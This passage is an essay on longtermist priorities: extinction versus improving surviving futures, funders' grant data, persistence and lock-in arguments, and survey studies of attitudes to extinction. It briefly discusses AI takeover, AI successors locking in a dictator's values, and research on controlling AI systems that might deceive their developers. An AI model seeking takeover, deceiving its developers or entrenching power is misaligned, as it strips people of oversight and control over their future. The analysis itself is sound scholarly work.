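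MacAskill, who took part in a live discussion that week, wrote that most AI safety work counted as improving the future under the definition. He didn't expect many people who understood the question to vote for reducing extinction risk.

The comments in *Discussion Thread* suggest that he was right to worry. One voter disagreed with the claim because they thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, and intelligent life from Earth would still exist after an AI takeover. Another thought the note about "our" was so far from the word's ordinary meaning that they ignored it and voted "fairly strongly agree". A third leaned towards disagreeing but would have leaned towards agreeing if the question had been about existential risk.

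Davidmanheim's essay for the week, *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), also changed the question, comparing work to improve surviving futures with work to reduce *existential* risk. He thought reducing existential risk was much more tractable, but granted that effective altruists had neglected the quality of the future more.

*Best of*, the organisers' closing post, includes a picture of where people stood on the scale in the final vote. The vote is weak evidence about what effective altruists would do with their money or careers, because voters chose whether to take part and two people at opposite ends of the scale could have wanted to fund the same alignment research. The comments are more useful because they show how easily even well-informed people mistake a question about extinction for one about existential risk.

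### What the grants show

Grants show what people chose to pay for, but funders usually report them by subject. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the most important source. The next table combines figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) with an outside estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

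| Funder and year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | About $29 million | About $2.6 million |

The Coefficient Giving figures for AI cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. Spending on AI rose greatly from 2024 to 2025, but its share of the combined total for the two subjects barely changed, going from about 85% to 84%.

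The largest recent grants are mostly for making AI systems safe. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be trying to deceive their developers. It also gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Resolution grant alone is more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in its entire 2025 round.

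*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI received about 86% of the roughly $34 million in that round. The author, who posted the analysis on the Forum, sorted 89 recommended organisations by subject after looking through their websites. After allowing for organisations that do several kinds of work, the author still put AI funding between $28 million and $31 million. About 6% of the total went to a mixed group that included fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

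The "AI" category could include some work on how good the future will be. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, applicants could ask to be considered by separate "Freedom" and "Fairness" evaluators in addition to the main group. Those names suggest an interest in how power is shared, but we can't tell from a breakdown by subject how much money served that purpose.

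The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 small grants to individuals and new projects between 2017 and 2026. They totalled just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund's managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's remit was broadly longtermist, but that in practice it had become mostly focused on AI risk over the last few years.

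All this is firm evidence that longtermist funders came to spend far more on AI, but weaker evidence that they spent less on anything else. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) includes a very quick look at Open Philanthropy's grants, which found more money for AI and about the same amount for other longtermist areas as in the previous five years or so. One reader pointed out that the public database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

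Work on recovering from catastrophes seems to have declined. Another reader was puzzled that the totals had stayed level, because ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had shrunk drastically, and two research centres on catastrophic risk had become smaller. The 2025 breakdown also records an impression that the Survival and Flourishing Fund used to support more work on nuclear war and general resilience. In 2025, catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity received only about $161,000, or half of one per cent. Recovery work might stop a collapse from becoming permanent, so the move towards AI may have left one of Bostrom's survivable classes with even less attention.

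Spending on non-drastic improvement is the hardest to measure because no major funder reports a total for it. Forethought guessed that Flourishing was 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. Using Coefficient Giving's $416 million for AI and biosecurity in 2025 as a rough measure of spending on survival, spending on improving the futures in which we survive would be between $4 million and $42 million a year. The published grants are consistent with either figure.

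There are some signs of growing interest. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three smaller rounds for causes its earlier rounds might not have supported: climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* credits the AI team at Longview, which advises large donors, with helping to start digital sentience as a field. But Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, and it describes the projects it supported that year mainly as work on catastrophic and existential risks. Its public *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which it is now closing, gave all of its $3.5 million to organisations working on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

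Judging by public figures, the research agenda has shifted more than the funding. For example, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety and governance as the main focus of this successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and governance explicitly includes how to run the world after AGI arrives. EA Funds also welcomes applications on "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, which would have been unusual for a fund of this kind a few years earlier, but it expects them to make up a small minority of grants. On its *Transformative AI Fund* page, EA Funds explains that it doesn't expect many people to apply for this work.

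## Why extinction came first in practice

Longtermist funders spend most of their money on AI safety and biosecurity, and much less on making surviving civilisations better. They may have good reasons, but the pattern could also have arisen because extinction is easy to describe, or because people take "existential risk" to mean extinction. Such causes would neither justify the priorities nor show that they were wrong.

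"Extinction first" also oversimplifies the pattern. Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI as part of improving futures that contain a great many beings, because an AI system that took over might go on to build a huge civilisation. The main question is why so little money went to improvements that don't involve stopping a takeover or a mass killing.

### Effects that last

Extinction is permanent, and most other changes probably aren't. Greaves and MacAskill define a *persistent state* as a condition that, once the world enters it, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and we can change the odds, the effects of our actions won't quickly fade.

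Their clearest example is the non-existence of humanity, since humans are very unlikely to evolve twice. They also give examples in which civilisation survives. An authoritarian leader might use superintelligent AI to crush all opposition, then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals. That successor wouldn't age and could copy itself indefinitely, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does.

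In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) sets out four conditions for making a lasting difference. The state we aim for must be better than the alternative, we must be able to make it more likely, and it must last once we achieve it. The alternative must also be one that would have lasted, which rules out improvements that later generations would soon have made anyway.

Suppose we adopt a fairer constitution, and in each later century there is a 1% chance that people abandon it. If we hadn't adopted it, there would have been a 4% chance each century that someone else did. The expected difference we make therefore shrinks by 5% a century and adds up to 20 centuries of the constitution's benefits in total. Now suppose we prevent extinction, and humanity afterwards faces a 0.01% risk of extinction per century. An extinct humanity never comes back, so the expected difference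 shrinks by only 0.01% a century and adds up to 10,000 centuries of civilisation.

These rates are invented, but they show where the advantage comes from. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it automatically meets the condition that the alternative would have lasted. Survival must also last, and that isn't guaranteed, which is why Thorstad's doubts about a safe future matter so much.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney's own calculation compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on pandemic prevention research to avoid an existential catastrophe. It doesn't compare survival with better values or institutions. Even for the comparison he makes, the results are mixed. The research does well if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions its advantage depends on tiny chances of astronomical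 benefits.

The worry about fading influence also applies to survivable catastrophes, since a tyranny that looks permanent might eventually fall. One reader in the online discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* came away thinking that existential risks other than extinction should be slightly less of a priority.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this reasoning implies a much narrower principle than maxipok. If the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade away, we should maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, a principle that MacAskill and Assadi call "Max-PS". It gives no weight to preventing dictatorships or other disasters that civilisation would outlast. It also gives no support to work on AI alignment, because a civilisation of AI systems that had killed every human would still have originated with humans.

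This is a serious problem for anyone who uses persistence to defend what longtermists have funded, since most of the money went to AI. If a takeover by misaligned AI would last, then AI could presumably also make a human constitution or a dictator's values last. If the takeover wouldn't last, preventing it matters much less for the far future. It would take a separate argument to show that AI systems will keep their own goals but not the goals people give them.

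MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They describe two main routes to lock-in. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check later versions against the original, which no human government can do with its officials. Groups could also divide up space and defend what they hold.

Short-lived events could also matter if they lead to one of these. In one of their examples, a dictator is secure in power for only ten years, but uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty. By then AGI has arrived and can make the regime permanent.

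They don't calculate the probability of lock-in, and people can easily mistake a long-lasting arrangement for a permanent one. Doubt about persistence is still a good reason to be sceptical of changes that nothing would hold in place, such as a better school curriculum, but it is a much weaker reason to neglect decisions about who controls AGI.

### How much we need to know

Beckstead pointed out that we can reduce existential risk without knowing much about the far future, whereas improving that future requires a view about what would be better. Someone stopping an engineered pandemic, for example, doesn't need to know how people will govern themselves in a million years.

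Some long-range predictions are easy. Tarsney notes that anyone who points a laser at the sky can predict where some of the light will be in a billion years, and even its colour. Effects that matter are usually hard to predict, but extinction makes one such prediction easy. If nobody is alive next century, nobody will be enjoying life a million years later.

Most social effects are much harder to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions got closer to chance about five years ahead, although Tarsney points out that they stayed better than chance. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts that we could use to test how accurately people predict more than a century ahead.

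However, preventing extinction does good only if the future is worth having, which is also a judgement about value. That judgement is less demanding than a plan for the ideal society, but it isn't trivial.

Uncertainty about whether a change is an improvement also lowers its expected value, but doesn't always eliminate it. Suppose we think a change in values has a 60% chance of making the future 1% better and a 40% chance of making it 1% worse. The expected gain is 0.2%, a fifth of what it would be if we were certain the change was good, but over a long enough future it could still be enormous.

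Some ways of improving the long-term future require less confidence about what is good. We don't need to know which moral view is correct to think people should have time to discuss it before anyone makes one view permanent. We also don't need a complete theory of the good to oppose a dictatorship that could last forever. The knowledge argument is a strong reason not to lock in our own values, and it also supports preventing others from locking in theirs.

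### Leaving it to the survivors

Extinction would leave no one to correct anything, but if humanity survives, later generations can deal with whatever is still wrong. They will probably know more than we do and have better tools, including AI advisers. If there is a 90% chance that they would soon correct some flaw themselves, correcting it now is worth only about a tenth as much as if the flaw were otherwise permanent.

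This is an argument from option value, the value of being able to choose later. It is the best reason for someone who cares about the quality of the future to work on survival first, and it is close to Bostrom's own reason for leaving much of the future to our descendants.

But the survivors may be unable to make the improvement. A group that wanted to use distant galaxies well couldn't if someone else already owned them. The survivors may also be unwilling to make it. A dictator, for example, might avoid moral arguments, or might know what is right and not care. Greater intelligence and wealth wouldn't necessarily help in either case.

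Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose most important decisions matter mainly because they affect the rest of the teenager's life. A teenager who drives carefully enough to survive could still sign a contract at eighteen that binds them for life.

Option value therefore favours preventing irreversible choices as well as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi suggest encouraging international agreements on AI rules or limits on computing power, to give people longer to deliberate before AGI arrives. Someone who wants to leave decisions to later generations has a strong reason to support this work, provided the delay doesn't create greater dangers. They have much less reason to work on flaws that people could still fix in a hundred years.

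### What people alive now would pay for

Preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone also saves the lives of people alive today, so longtermists can work on it with people who have never thought about the distant future.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, in *Post 45*, a blog post from February 2022, argues that introductions to effective altruism should rely on two claims. AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda thinks that either claim could justify spending a career on the problem, and doesn't identify as a longtermist. (Nanda's own best guess for AI was 10 to 20%.)

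Two months later, Scott Alexander's blog post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) similarly argued that telling people they and everyone they know might die is a stronger pitch than asking them to value their distant descendants. Alexander thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagreed in practice.

Alexander had to invent a choice on which short-termists and longtermists would disagree, between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options do as much good in expectation as saving 100 million lives, so a short-termist might be indifferent between them. A longtermist would try to prevent the war because of all the people who could live afterwards. Alexander doubted that anyone would face such a choice.

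In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) quantify the overlap. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth buying even if future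 generations don't matter.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley call a low bar but don't defend in detail. If the package achieved half as much, the benefits to Americans would fall below its cost. Their best guess is 0.5 points.

Their argument for preventing catastrophes that threaten people now doesn't extend to what they call "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's prospects but do little for the present generation. Their main example is a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They hope citizens might pay for some of these goods out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

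Even more than a refuge, a slightly better division of distant galaxies would mainly benefit people in the far future rather than those alive today. This helps explain why it has had so few backers, but it doesn't show that longtermists should neglect it. Governments and ordinary donors have reasons to fund work that also benefits the present generation, so people who care about the far future may do more good by funding what nobody else will.

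The answer depends on whether other funders contribute. Shulman and Thornley accept that they often don't, because everyone benefits from a safer world but hardly anyone gains enough to pay for it alone. Longtermists can help by campaigning and doing early research. Agreement makes that work more likely to succeed, an advantage over projects that depend on controversial views about value.

In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill warned against promoting a means instead of the goal behind it. Someone who joins only because AI might kill them may leave if the danger recedes, or may decide that aligned AI would benefit them so much that a small risk is worth taking. They may also overlook that people could solve alignment and then use AI to lock in poor values. MacAskill thought this could lose a large share of the future's expected value.

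### Deadlines and neglected problems

Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that preventing it can't wait. Alexander cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make transformative AI look closer. If people have only a few years to make advanced AI safe, they might reasonably leave the details of a good society until afterwards.

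But some of those details have the same deadline. MacAskill and Assadi expect the development of AGI to be one of the main moments of lock-in, and think that decisions about digital minds and space could follow soon after. If people wait until AGI is safely under control to work on these details, whoever controls it may already have made the important choices.

We must survive before we can flourish, but that doesn't tell us which work to do first. Project B, which made the futures where we survive better, was worth doing even though there was a 20% chance that nobody would survive to benefit. Urgency is a good reason to put off work that would be just as useful in fifty years, such as settling most questions about how a distant civilisation should organise its art or cities, but it isn't a reason to put off work on decisions that AGI could make permanent.

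Neglect was once a strong reason to choose AI safety. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a key focus on the safety and governance of superintelligence, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. They said neglect was crucial to their argument and were unsure whether strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

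Funding is now far larger, as Coefficient Giving's recent grants show. Extra money usually achieves less once funders have paid for the best projects, and some projects make others less useful. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting over a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

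AI safety may still need much more money, because AI systems have become more capable and the problem may have grown faster than the budget. But the 2021 argument from neglect doesn't automatically apply in 2026. Work on improving futures in which humanity survives is now more neglected than AI safety, even if good projects are also harder to find.

### Easier to define, measure and explain

A funder might also favour work on extinction risk because extinction is easier to define than other losses, which has little to do with whether that work is the best use of money. Humans either exist or they don't, while people can argue forever about whether a civilisation has lost 5% of its potential. It is less clear what counts as extinction if conscious machines replace us, but the definition works well for asteroids and most pandemics.

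Progress in reducing extinction risk can also be easier to measure. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had found over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, for a total of $71 million. There is no similar record of progress towards better values in the far future. But if measurability had been funders' main criterion, they should have preferred asteroids to AI. The next table compares Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, assuming an average of 10²⁴ future lives if humanity doesn't die out early.

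| Work | Basis for the estimate | Equivalent future lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | Impact rates and detection costs, with assumptions about survival and deflection | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | An extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 over 100 years, averaged from two published estimates, and World Bank costs | 200 million |
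| AI safety and policy | Expert judgement and the authors' own assumptions | 1 trillion |

The figure for AI is the highest but has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide it. Longtermists were evidently willing to spend most of their money on a problem they couldn't measure well, so the difficulty of measuring better futures can't by itself explain why they spent so little on them.

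Ease of explanation is a more plausible cause, since both Nanda and Alexander recommended existential risk as the simpler message. Their posts show what some influential people wanted to tell newcomers, but not that the message changed any grants. MacAskill also cited message testing by Rethink Priorities, a research group, in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated members of the public. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did better than "existential risk" as labels. When people rated how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last. If longtermists had simply chosen the message that was easiest to promote, they would probably have said less about AI.

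The double meaning of "existential risk" could also have subtly focused people on extinction. Nanda's post switches between a 1% chance of "x-risk" from AI and a 1% chance of human extinction, as if they were the same. A reader could easily accept Bostrom's broad definition, hear only examples of everyone dying, and conclude that preventing deaths was all that was needed. This would explain why people overlooked futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, though not why they overlooked smaller improvements, which the definition leaves out anyway. There is no direct evidence that the wording affected how people spent money.

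### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Longtermists might also have focused on extinction because it seems uniquely terrible to them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used Parfit's comparison of three outcomes to test whether other people share that reaction.

The researchers asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second meant they found extinction *uniquely* bad.

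The researchers randomly gave people different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and have a long future, but couldn't recover from extinction. In a fourth, humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

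The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The students and the existential-risk group saw only the plain version and the very good future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People prioritising existential risk |
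|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most people thought, without a prompt, that the first 80% of deaths made more difference than the end of humanity. Schubert and colleagues explain this partly by people's concern for the immediate victims, since larger shares found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when humans were sterilised rather than killed. In the US sample, the increase for sterilisation was too small to be statistically significant. People also seem to think little about the long term unless reminded.

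The biggest change came when participants were told that the future would be very good. In the British sample, this raised the share to 77%, from 50% with the reminder alone. How bad extinction seems therefore depends strongly on how good people expect the future to be. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, most expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better one also tended to think extinction worse.

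The researchers told participants that humanity would reach the same excellent future whether or not 80% of people died first. The experimental result supports concern about extinction only if that assumption is realistic. Participants didn't have to consider whether survivors would use their opportunities well, which is the main question for anyone trying to improve the future. Someone who expects survivors to waste most of their potential can accept the result and still think that improving their future is as important as preventing extinction.

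Most people who prioritised existential risk found extinction uniquely bad even without being promised a very good future. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking made this judgement, compared with 35 of 37 in the version that described a very good future. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for working on existential risk, but people could also have learned it after joining the field, from Parfit's example or from the people they worked with. Schubert and colleagues questioned them only once, so the study can't show which came first.

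The study also has a terminology problem. Schubert and colleagues mention that existential risk includes drastic losses of potential, but say they are concentrating on extinction. They call the fourth group "existential risk mitigators", although some of its members may have cared most about preventing a permanent dictatorship.

Public opinion can't easily explain longtermists' priorities, because the public doesn't share them. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. However, when an earlier sample of 185 people considered the statement on its own, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority.

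The typical American estimate in both samples was a 5% chance of extinction within a century, so thinking it almost impossible wasn't why people ranked it low. But the typical person in the earlier sample thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these views. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the typical threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change those priorities. Such brief training is a poor substitute for years among people who talk about the far future, but the result suggests that the arithmetic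 alone doesn't produce longtermist priorities.

None of these experiments measured how people choose between preventing extinction and improving a future in which humanity survives, or why funders approve one grant and reject another. Records of rejected proposals would be better evidence, especially if they showed how funders treated equally promising work on survival and on the quality of the future. These records could still mislead, because researchers tend to propose what they think someone will pay for. EA Funds expects few applications for work on flourishing futures, but that may be partly because funders have rarely supported it.
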